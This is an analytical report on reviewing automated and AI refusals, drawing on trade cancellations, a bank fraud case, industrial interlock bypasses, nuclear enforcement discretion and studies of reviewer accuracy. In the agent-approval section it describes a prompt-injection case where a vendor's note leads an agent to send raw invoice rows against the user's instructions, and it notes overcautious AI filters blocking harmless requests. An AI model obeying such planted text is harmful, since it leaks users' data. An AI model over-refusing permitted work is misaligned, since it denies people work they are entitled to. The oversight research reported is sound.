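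In June 2024, a technical fault made Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appear to trade at about $185 instead of more than $600,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades at the very low prices and allowed no appeal. But some Interactive Brokers customers, hoping for a bargain, had placed orders to buy at the market price, and they paid up to about $742,000 a share when trading resumed. The exchange rejected the broker's request to cancel those purchases, and the broker reported a loss of about $48 million. Fixed rules made the decisions fast and predictable but gave no relief to buyers misled by the same fault.

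Exchanges have since relied less on these reviews. During regular hours, automatic price bands now prevent most trades far from recent prices, and since 2022 trades inside the bands have generally been exempt from review. As with the EU's instant payments, the designers reduced the number of urgent decisions instead of trying to make people decide faster. Warnings before a trade can also catch mistakes, but traders can click past them, as one did at Citigroup.

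### What central bankers said about the human in the loop

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does. She argued that the existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that better accountability arrangements may be needed. Seers (2026) described the speech as a possible change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

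Other officials had already moved in this direction. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards for regulators, thought overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. In June, the FSB warned in draft guidance that monitoring agents in real time becomes impractical as firms use more of them.

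In its final guidance, the FSB asks for more human oversight, but only of some actions. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the October version calls intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. This is compatible with Breeden's view, since she doubted only that people could approve every action.

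Each trigger causes refusals that last until someone reviews them, so a bank needs to estimate how many cases a trigger will produce before setting it. An executive who must answer for the results has an incentive to choose sensible triggers and hire enough reviewers, but a customer whose payment is stuck also needs someone on duty who can release it. According to Mondaq, human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the knowledge, authority and time to question the system.

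For trading, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. American exchanges already halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls by 7 percent before the last part of the day, and trading then resumes without anyone's approval. An automatic restart suits a panic, which may pass, but after a halt caused by faulty AI models it would let the same models trade again. Someone would first have to identify the faulty models and disconnect them.

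Breeden also asked how customers should authorise agents to make several payments, and who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. A customer could give an agent standing permission to buy groceries up to a weekly limit, and any other payment would be stopped until the customer answers. Mondaq reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said US regulators' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

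### One company payment near the cut-off

Suppose that at 3:30 p.m. on a Friday, a British furniture maker orders its bank to pay £1.2 million to its timber supplier. The bank's cut-off for large same-day payments is 5 p.m. The company received new account details for the supplier by email on Wednesday, and the name on the new account doesn't match the supplier's. The bank's AI payment assistant refuses the payment and sends the case to an analyst.

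If the payment is late, the supplier will postpone a weekend delivery and the factory will lose £15,000 of production. If a criminal sent the email, the company could lose the whole payment, but the bank expects to recover a quarter of it, which would leave a loss of £900,000. Based on past cases with the same warning signs, the bank estimates a 10 percent chance of fraud.

| Choice | Expected loss |
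|---|---|
| Release the payment | £90,000 |
| Refuse it | £13,500 |
| Telephone the supplier before deciding | £3,250 |

The last figure allows £100 for the analyst's time. It assumes that the supplier confirms nine in ten genuine payments before the cut-off, and that a criminal fools the analyst in one in 50 frauds. By the earlier formula, the bank should override the refusal only if the chance of fraud is below about 1.6 percent. If the supplier confirms the payment, the chance of fraud falls from 10 percent to about 0.25 percent, which is low enough to override the refusal. If nobody answers, it stays at about 10 percent and the payment should remain blocked.

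The analyst must call the supplier on a number from an old contract, because a criminal could have put a false number in the email. The furniture maker's finance director can confirm that the company wants to pay, but not who owns the new account. If the supplier's old account is still open, paying into it avoids the risk without delaying the timber.

This payment is above the analyst's limit, so the duty fraud manager must also agree to any override. The company's account manager at the bank has no vote, because they have an interest in keeping the company happy. The two reviewers decide by 4:45, which leaves 15 minutes to send the money.

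The finance director may say that the delay will do much more harm. If the loss from delay were above £100,000, the formula would favour releasing the payment even if nobody answered the telephone. But criminals often invent urgency, and may have misled the finance director. The fraud manager should ask for evidence of the loss, such as the delivery contract, and should treat an unexplained deadline as a further sign of fraud.

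If the supplier can't be reached by 4:45, the fraud manager keeps the payment blocked, and the bank tells the company why and what evidence would release it. Under the British rules, the bank could hold the payment only until the end of Thursday, but the analyst should call again when the supplier opens on Monday. The bank may owe the company interest and charges for the delay, though probably not the factory's lost production. The company is also too large for the British reimbursement scheme, so it would bear most of any loss from fraud. The reviewers should therefore base their decision on the company's possible losses, which are much larger than the bank's.

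## Reviewing refusals in infrastructure

Power stations, chemical plants and electricity networks have dealt with automatic refusals for decades. A machine blocks a command because a pressure is too high or a gate is open, and staff need a way to override the block when the machine is wrong or when an emergency makes the blocked action safer. The equipment and licensing rules that govern these refusals don't involve AI, so they are analogies for reviewing AI refusals. Government guidance from 2025 and 2026 directly addresses AI in infrastructure, but mostly covers controlling what an AI system does rather than reviewing what it refuses.

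### Permits to bypass an interlock

An interlock stops an operation while conditions are unsafe, but staff sometimes have good reason to bypass one, for example to replace a faulty sensor without stopping the plant. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in industries such as chemicals and oil, a plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. Schneider Electric, which makes such systems, quotes these requirements in a product manual.

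Companies apply these conditions through a written permit, which records the reason for the bypass, the substitute protection, the time limit and the steps for restoring the interlock. The approver should be someone who doesn't gain from keeping production going. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, describes a procedure for bypass valves that needs approval from both the head of the business and the process safety leader. According to another article on the site, staff should track active bypasses and audit their use.

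The requirement for substitute protection is the most useful part for reviewing AI refusals. If a tank's high-level switch is out of service, a worker with a radio might watch the gauge and stop the pump by hand. This substitute lowers H, the harm of a wrongful release in the earlier formula. In most of the review procedures described so far, reviewers decide only whether to release the request, not how to protect people afterwards.

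*Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the American chemical safety industry body CCPS, advises caution about approving a bypass while the plant is unstable. It also recommends rechecking long-running permits in case conditions have changed. The advice about instability is hard to follow, because operators are most likely to want a bypass urgently when the plant is unstable.

### The explosion at Illiopolis

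On 23 April 2004, an explosion killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) traces the explosion to a bypassed interlock. The factory made PVC in groups of similar reactors. The interlock kept a reactor's bottom valve shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 pounds per square inch.

The previous owner, Borden Chemical, had added a bypass for emergencies. If a reactor overheated, operators might need to connect it to an empty one, but by then the interlock would keep the valve shut because the pressure was too high. They could open the valve anyway by attaching an emergency air hose to it. The procedure required a supervisor's permission, but the supervisor didn't have to be there, and anyone could reach the hose.

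The operator responsible died, so the Board had to reconstruct what he did. It concluded that he was cleaning one reactor and went to another by mistake, which was running at about 70 psi. When the valve wouldn't open, he probably thought it was broken and used the hose. The shift supervisor said the operator had not asked permission. About 15,000 pounds of flammable vinyl chloride escaped. Nothing alerted his colleagues to the bypass, so they probably assumed equipment had failed. They were still trying to relieve the pressure when the gas exploded.

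The interlock's refusal was correct, but the operator had no easy way to find out why the valve was shut. The pressure readings were upstairs, and operators on the lower level didn't normally carry radios. The person who could review the refusal was also hard to reach. When Formosa bought the factory in 2002, it removed the group leaders, who had known when a bypass was appropriate, and left one shift supervisor in charge of the whole plant.

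Managers had several warnings. In 1992, a hazard analysis recommended having a supervisor witness every bypass and replacing the hose with a key, but Borden did neither. Two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into a tank. Formosa retrained its staff and set a 1 April deadline for a new design but could not agree on one in time.

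After the explosion, Formosa's three other PVC plants began to require a written permit signed by a manager, alternative safeguards, and a new assessment every 24 hours. The Board thought such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths.

Physical controls can fail too. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor valve had two locks, and two operators each held one key. In May 2005, one operator gave his key to the other, who went to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Two-person approval gives no protection if the second person hands over their authority without checking the case. Disabled interlocks also remain a problem. The Board's report on a 2018 fire in Texas, *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), lists one among the safety issues.

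### Emergency authority at nuclear reactors

A US reactor's licence limits how the plant may run and specifies what its staff must do when equipment fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers three ways to depart from these requirements.

| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departure | The public needs protection immediately and no permitted action would clearly provide it | At least a licensed senior operator at the plant | Approval before the action |
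| Enforcement discretion | An unexpected, temporary breach leaves no time to change the licence | The NRC's regional administrator or a delegate, with headquarters' agreement | Decision by telephone, paperwork within days |
| Emergency licence amendment | The plant needs a formal change quickly | The NRC | Slower, but without advance public notice |

#### When minutes count

The emergency rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from a license condition or technical specification without getting the regulator's approval first. Under 50.54(y), a senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the departure, as the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains.

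It makes sense to leave this decision to a senior operator, who is already in the control room, can see the instruments and has passed the regulator's examinations. Anyone outside would have to learn what was happening before judging it. The rule allows departures only to protect the public, which limits the risk of abuse because an operator can't use it to avoid the cost of a shutdown. A hospital or utility could copy this by letting one trained person on each shift override certain refusals when lives are at risk.

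Newer US rules for commercial reactors contain the same emergency power. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may adjust its output to follow electricity demand only if an automatic system or a licensed operator at the plant can immediately refuse outside demands that might make it unsafe.

#### When there are hours to spare

Suppose a plant's licence lets it run for 72 hours with a backup generator out of service, but the repair will take 84. Normally the plant would have to shut down. The NRC considers steady operation and full shutdown the two safest states, and moving between them can add risk. Shutting down because of a 12-hour overrun might therefore not improve safety. The plant's operator can ask the NRC not to enforce the limit for those 12 hours.

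The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out how a nuclear plant can ask the NRC not to enforce a requirement. The plant raises the problem informally as early as it can. If there is no time to amend the licence, the plant makes its case in a conference call, which the NRC records where possible. The plant must explain the cause, the dangers, the repair schedule and the measures that will reduce the risk in the meantime. The regional administrator then gives an answer and, if the request is granted, says which requirement the NRC will not enforce and for how long. Whatever the answer, the plant has two working days to send a written request, and the NRC has two working days to reply in writing.

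One of the tests is numerical:

added risk = (chance of core damage per year during the repair − normal chance per year) × length of the exemption in years

The added chance of core damage should be no more than 5 in 10 million. If the missing generator raised the yearly chance from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, running for 12 extra hours would add about 0.5 in 10 million, and the plant would reach the limit after about 110 hours. Instead of calculating the risk, the plant can make a well-supported argument without numbers. Most people who review AI refusals could not calculate the added risk this way, but they could still set a time limit and ask for substitute protection.

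The process fails closed, because the plant must obey its licence while the NRC considers the request, even if that means shutting down the reactor. If the NRC withdraws its permission early, the plant has six hours to explain how it will return to compliance. Longer exemptions need extra justification, although the manual gives the threshold as five days in one place and 72 hours in another.

The NRC stresses that a plant with permission is still violating its licence. The regulator can still penalise the plant for whatever caused the problem, which discourages plants from neglecting maintenance and relying on a telephone call to get permission. A deployer could likewise investigate why its staff needed an override, even if the override was right.

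This route is too slow for an emergency that develops in minutes. The call normally includes at least nine officials from the region and headquarters, although the administrator can go ahead without some of them. The route is still in use. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* reports that the NRC was renewing its reporting requirements in 2026.

### Cutting off customers to save the network

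Operators of electricity networks have similar emergency authority. When power lines or generators can't meet demand, operators may have to disconnect some customers (*load shedding*) to prevent a much larger blackout. In North America, reliability standards make control-room staff responsible for keeping the network stable in real time, and these staff can shed load without asking a superior. Power stations and local utilities must follow their instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A station that can't comply must tell the operator, who can then try something else.

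Operators do not always use the authority they have. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, could have shed load beforehand but did not, partly because their alarm system had failed and they didn't know how serious the situation was. A joint inquiry by the two governments recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. Reviewers of AI refusals need the same protection.

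### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the opening of valves in a water plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), other US agencies and partners in six countries.

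CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. On that view, a utility shouldn't rely on a language model's refusal as its main protection against a dangerous command. CISA notes that language models are mostly used in business networks, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery.

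Under the guidance, any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. CISA also warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

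The agencies of five of the countries issued a successor on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) says it covers agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists human approval for high-risk actions, narrow permissions and gradual deployment among its main recommendations. Edwards's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (2026) presents it as building on the 2025 document, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* was still citing that October.

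A utility that adds approval steps needs enough staff to answer them, as Waymo's backlog showed.

CISA has also asked infrastructure operators to prepare for a cyberattack in which they can't trust the internet or their suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that they should be able to work in isolation for weeks or months, and should rehearse switching to manual operation. An isolated utility could not ask an AI developer to lift a block, even if it had joined the developer's access programme. Someone on site must therefore be able to bypass the AI system, and the equipment must work without it.

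### Where the interlock analogy fails

An interlock has a stated trigger and a known hazard. At Illiopolis, the trigger was a pressure above 10 psi and the hazard was a release of flammable gas. Someone considering a bypass could read the pressure, work out what might go wrong and arrange other protection. A language model's refusal may have no stated trigger or known hazard. If the model's only explanation is that it can't help with an unsafe operation, the reviewer doesn't know whether it detected a real danger or merely reacted to the word "override".

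Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because it can generate a plausible explanation that is unrelated to why it refused. CISA notes that language models are often opaque, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's answers, so if a model accepts a command on the second attempt, that doesn't show the command was safe.

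These limits undermine each part of the bypass permit. A reviewer who doesn't know the hazard can't choose substitute protection or tell when the danger has passed. The best alternative is to ignore the model's wording and check for every serious hazard the command could cause.

Overriding an AI refusal can, however, be safer in one respect than bypassing an interlock. The override can release a single command and leave the ordinary interlocks working, whereas the air hose at Illiopolis removed the protection on the valve. This depends on keeping the AI controller separate from the interlocks. If a utility has removed an interlock because the AI system seemed to make it unnecessary, the reviewer may be overriding the only safeguard.

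An unexplained refusal is still evidence of danger, but the chance that it is correct depends on how often commands are unsafe. Suppose a controller refuses 90 percent of unsafe commands and 2 percent of safe ones. In calm weather, 10 out of 10,000 commands are unsafe. The controller refuses nine of those and about 200 safe ones, so only about 4 percent of its refusals are correct. During a storm, 200 out of 10,000 commands are unsafe. The controller refuses 180 of those and 196 safe ones, so about 48 percent of its refusals are correct. A supervisor who learned over a quiet summer that the controller's refusals are nearly always wrong would badly underestimate how often they are correct in a storm.

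Unusual readings might also make the controller refuse more safe commands in a storm, which would lower the 48 percent. A utility could estimate both rates by testing the controller on records of past storms.

### A refused switching command in a storm

Suppose a storm cuts power to a care home, where batteries will keep several residents' ventilators running until 8 p.m. At 7 p.m., a control engineer tells the AI controller to close a remote switch, which would supply the home from a neighbouring line. The controller refuses, and the only reason it gives is that it can't confirm the operation is safe. If the refusal stands, the utility can send a generator, but fallen trees may block the road. Moving the residents would take 40 minutes, so the shift supervisor must decide by 7:20. A real utility would follow its own switching rules.

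| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | AI controller | Blocks the command, saves the readings it used and alerts the shift supervisor |
| 7:02 | Control engineer | Records the 8 p.m. deadline, sends the generator and warns the care home |
| 7:04 | Shift supervisor | Checks whether a repair crew has a safety lock on the line; if so, the refusal stands |
| 7:06 | Shift supervisor | Calls the field crews to learn where everyone is and whether anyone has reported fallen wires |
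| 7:11 | Shift supervisor | Checks for an unrepaired fault and for overload, using instruments that don't depend on the AI controller |
| 7:16 | Shift supervisor | Upholds or overrides the refusal, with a written reason, substitute protection and an expiry time of 7:25 |
| 7:18 | Control engineer | After an override, confirms that nothing has changed and closes the switch through the conventional controls |
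| 7:20 | Care home manager | If the power is still off, starts moving the residents |

The supervisor can override the refusal without calling a manager but cannot remove a repair crew's lock. Substitute protection could include a crew member watching the most exposed stretch of line, in radio contact with the control room. The conventional controls should keep their own interlocks, and the line's automatic protection should still disconnect it if there is a fault.

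The earlier formula shows why the checks matter. Assume that energising an unsafe line would do as much harm as leaving the ventilators without power. Without a fallback, the supervisor should override when the chance of danger is below 50 percent, and the storm figure of 48 percent would just qualify. If a generator has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time, it cuts the expected harm of waiting by nine tenths. The threshold then falls to about 9 percent, so the supervisor needs more evidence that the line is safe before overriding.

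If the checks would reveal 95 percent of real dangers but find nothing, nine of the 180 unsafe commands remain among 205 refusals. The chance of danger is then about 4 percent, so the supervisor should override. If the storm has cut off some of the crews and the checks would reveal only 80 percent of dangers, 36 unsafe commands remain among 232 refusals. The chance of danger is then about 16 percent, so the switch should stay open while the generator is on its way. If the crew reports that the road is blocked, the threshold rises again, and the supervisor should reconsider at once.

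An override ends when the switch closes or at 7:25, whichever comes first. The engineer then confirms that the controller is back in its normal state, so the next command gets a full check. After the storm, engineers can run the saved command through the controller several times to look for the cause of the refusal.

The controller may refuse dozens of commands during the same storm. If the refusals share a cause, such as a lost feed of weather data, the supervisor should not have to review them one at a time. The utility could set a threshold in advance, such as five unexplained refusals in 10 minutes, for returning the affected area to conventional control. Engineers would then check each command using the procedures they followed before the utility installed the AI controller, which they can do quickly only if they have kept practicing them.

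## How accurately people review automated decisions

The storm example assumed that the supervisor's checks would reveal 80 or 95 percent of real dangers. In recent experiments, people approving AI agents' actions caught a much smaller share. Those experiments apply to refusals only by analogy, as do older studies of judges and child-welfare staff who work with risk scores. Utah's prescription pilot is direct evidence, but its standard for the AI's refusals was the physicians' own judgement, so it couldn't show how often the physicians were wrong.

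### People who approve agents' actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reviewer's accuracy depends on what the screen shows. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains malicious instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

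The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different screen. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third also gave the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, plus a sentence connecting the relevant earlier steps to the action, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

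| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time | Cost of review in the earlier worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | 36.4 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | 31.2 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | 26.8 |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | 23.2 |

The last column gives the cost of a review, calculated from these error rates with the earlier formula. In that worked case, refusing every request costs 38 units. Review based only on a short description is barely better than that, but review with the best screen costs much less. The calculation is rough because only 5 percent of requests in the worked case are harmful, compared with half in the experiment, and people may look less carefully when harmful requests are rare.

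Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether connecting the facts helped. After adjustment, the last screen reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the margin of error ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of forbidden requests.

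In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40.3 percent of these. This is only a rough error rate, because it includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of them allowed and few would call harmful. Without the call, they approved about 32 percent.

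For a second group, a model checked each action first and stopped ten, including all seven that went too far. This comes closest to reviewing a refusal, because the model had stopped the action and a person decided whether to release it. Participants released those seven actions 46.1 percent of the time. The stop doesn't seem to have made them warier, perhaps because the prompt described the action but not why the model had stopped it.

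A third group wrote their own rules in advance for categories such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions referred to them. Some of this group joined later and were not randomly assigned. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so reviewers' confidence isn't a reliable sign that they are catching mistakes.

### Judges and child-welfare staff

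Professionals might review decisions more accurately than volunteers in a simulation, who have little at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, which are similar to refusals, and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

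It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases help show what would happen if the program decided alone. The researchers then compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that judges didn't score badly just for being lenient.

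About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The roughly 10 percent who did better than the program were no more experienced than their colleagues. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

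*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the riskiest for mandatory investigation. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. A software fault then caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did.

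Staff investigated 66 percent of flagged reports, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They did better when an error made the score too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Those decisions look sound, since more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated reports.

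Staff overrode only 43 percent of mistaken flags, which are the closest equivalent to wrongful refusals. Some of the families whose flags were not overridden may have warranted an investigation anyway, because a report's corrected score could be too low for a flag but still high. Even so, the study is better evidence that people notice dangers the system missed than that they correct its excessive caution.

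### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured accuracy differently. Angelova and colleagues used defendants' behavior after release to compare the judges with a working program. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared the staff's decisions with a corrected score. Both findings could be true of the same office, because people can do better than a faulty program and still do worse than a working one.

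The hotline staff also had more information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's original records, which still contained the correct data. They had learned the job before the score existed. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The report contained facts that the program ignored, but only a few judges used them well.

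Reviewers' accuracy also depends on the type of error. If a fault wipes out a family's past reports, anyone who looks up the family can see the contradiction, but an ordinary forecasting mistake leaves nothing to look up. By analogy, a pharmacist should be good at spotting that a prescribing system has read the wrong weight, and much less good at judging whether a filter has misread a stranger's intentions.

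Feedback may also explain part of the difference. A judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. An investigation shows whether a family needed help, and call workers can learn from the result if somebody tells them. When reviewers uphold an AI refusal, they, like the judges, never find out what would have happened otherwise.

Some overrides correct a cutoff rather than an individual judgement. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) used preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a risk score, and suggested that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who released more people could improve results without being better at judging which defendants are riskier. Angelova and colleagues excluded this effect by holding the release rate constant. The effect could be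 large for AI filters, such as Fable 5's, that developers set to block some probably harmless requests. But the developer could get the same improvement by moving the cutoff, without paying for reviewers.

Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a bail reform in Kentucky in which judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, though, many young people avoided longer sentences because judges departed from a sentencing tool. Hospital reviewers might override more refusals for confident senior doctors than for junior ones with equally good reasons.

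### Automation bias in the laboratory and at work

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either, so reviewers are most useful on the kinds of refusals they judge more accurately than the filter does.

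The 2026 experiments give little reason to expect reviewers to do better now. People with the best screen rejected about 76 percent of forbidden requests, while Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 89.2 percent of violations in a separate test. The cases were different, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But the results suggest that a good program might do at least as well as a person at spotting violations that it can trace through a system's records.

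Automation bias could account for some of the losses, but estimates of it vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public on identifying aircraft, and found automation bias rates of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of errors, not of all scans, so the clinicians weren't necessarily more prone to the bias than the people identifying aircraft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

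Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine experiments that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks. People who review AI refusals are more like these experts, unless their employer rewards them for speed.

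People also follow a machine's recommendations for reasons other than trust. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that mistakes did judges less harm when they could share the blame with the recommendation. A reviewer who upholds an AI's refusal can share the blame in the same way. Training reviewers to question the machine wouldn't change that, but the protection for reasonable overrides described earlier might.

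A more accurate system can make its reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those working with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. A deployer that improves its filter should therefore check whether its reviewers still read the cases.

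### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms, because governments accept them on the condition that a person supervises them. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, the condition makes the algorithm look safer than it is, and the employee who signs off takes the blame for a choice that senior officials made.

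The Indiana Supreme Court in 2010 and the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that this discretion may be a weak safeguard, although they studied bail, where the judge has a narrower task.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that evidence. In June 2026, the Lancet published a related criticism of medical AI, which Knight summarises as saying that a human in the loop often provides symbolic reassurance rather than substantive protection.

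*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. It cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the recommendations lost influence over time. Defenders of oversight can use these findings to argue that people, at least in court, don't simply follow automated recommendations. But the review also concludes that these tools have had a very modest effect at most, which weakens that argument because a judge who ignores a score isn't correcting its mistakes.

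De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that every system will sometimes have a software fault. If Allegheny County had let the program decide alone, nobody could have caught any of the wrong scores.

Knight also criticises oversight that amounts to a signature, but she wants to improve it. She recommends giving reviewers the inputs, rules and reasoning that the system used, and testing whether this makes decisions more accurate. Reviewers also need time to use this material, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think helped the hotline staff. Knight describes a World Economic Forum article that proposes escalating serious cases with the right evidence and learning from how they turn out. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an auditable record that links the source data to the recommendation, the decision and its effects, which would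 make that learning easier. These proposals are sensible, and Hossain and colleagues' results support giving reviewers the information. But Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring whether they worked.

Green's argument applies less well to refusals. An agency can decline to adopt a bad risk score, but if a hospital abolishes its reviewers, wrongful refusals go uncorrected. Even a mediocre reviewer can be better than none if the harm from wrongful releases is small enough. The danger he describes still exists, because a company with an overcautious filter can point to its appeals desk instead of fixing the filter.

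### Two pressures on the reviewer

Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated decision, favours allowing an action when an agent proposes it and blocking it when the system has refused. Participants in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan were approving an agent's actions, so the rates at which they approved forbidden ones don't predict how often people reviewing refusals would wrongly overturn them.

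Fear of blame can also push reviewers to uphold a refusal, while pressure from a doctor waiting on the telephone can push them to release the request. None of these studies separates the two effects. An experiment could do so by giving reviewers the same requests with or without a notice that the system had refused, and with or without a message from the requester urging release. Comparing the four groups would show how strong each pressure is and whether one changes the other.

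Until somebody tests this, a deployer shouldn't assume that the pressures cancel out, because they may act on different cases. The overall overturn rate could look reasonable even if persistent requesters obtain releases they shouldn't have and people who politely accept a refusal stay blocked.

### What the reviewer should see

The screen should start with the exact request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, forbidden approvals fell from 55.0 to 43.3 percent when the actual file and recipient were added. For a prescription, the equivalent details are the drug, dose, route and patient, taken from the ordering system rather than the AI's summary.

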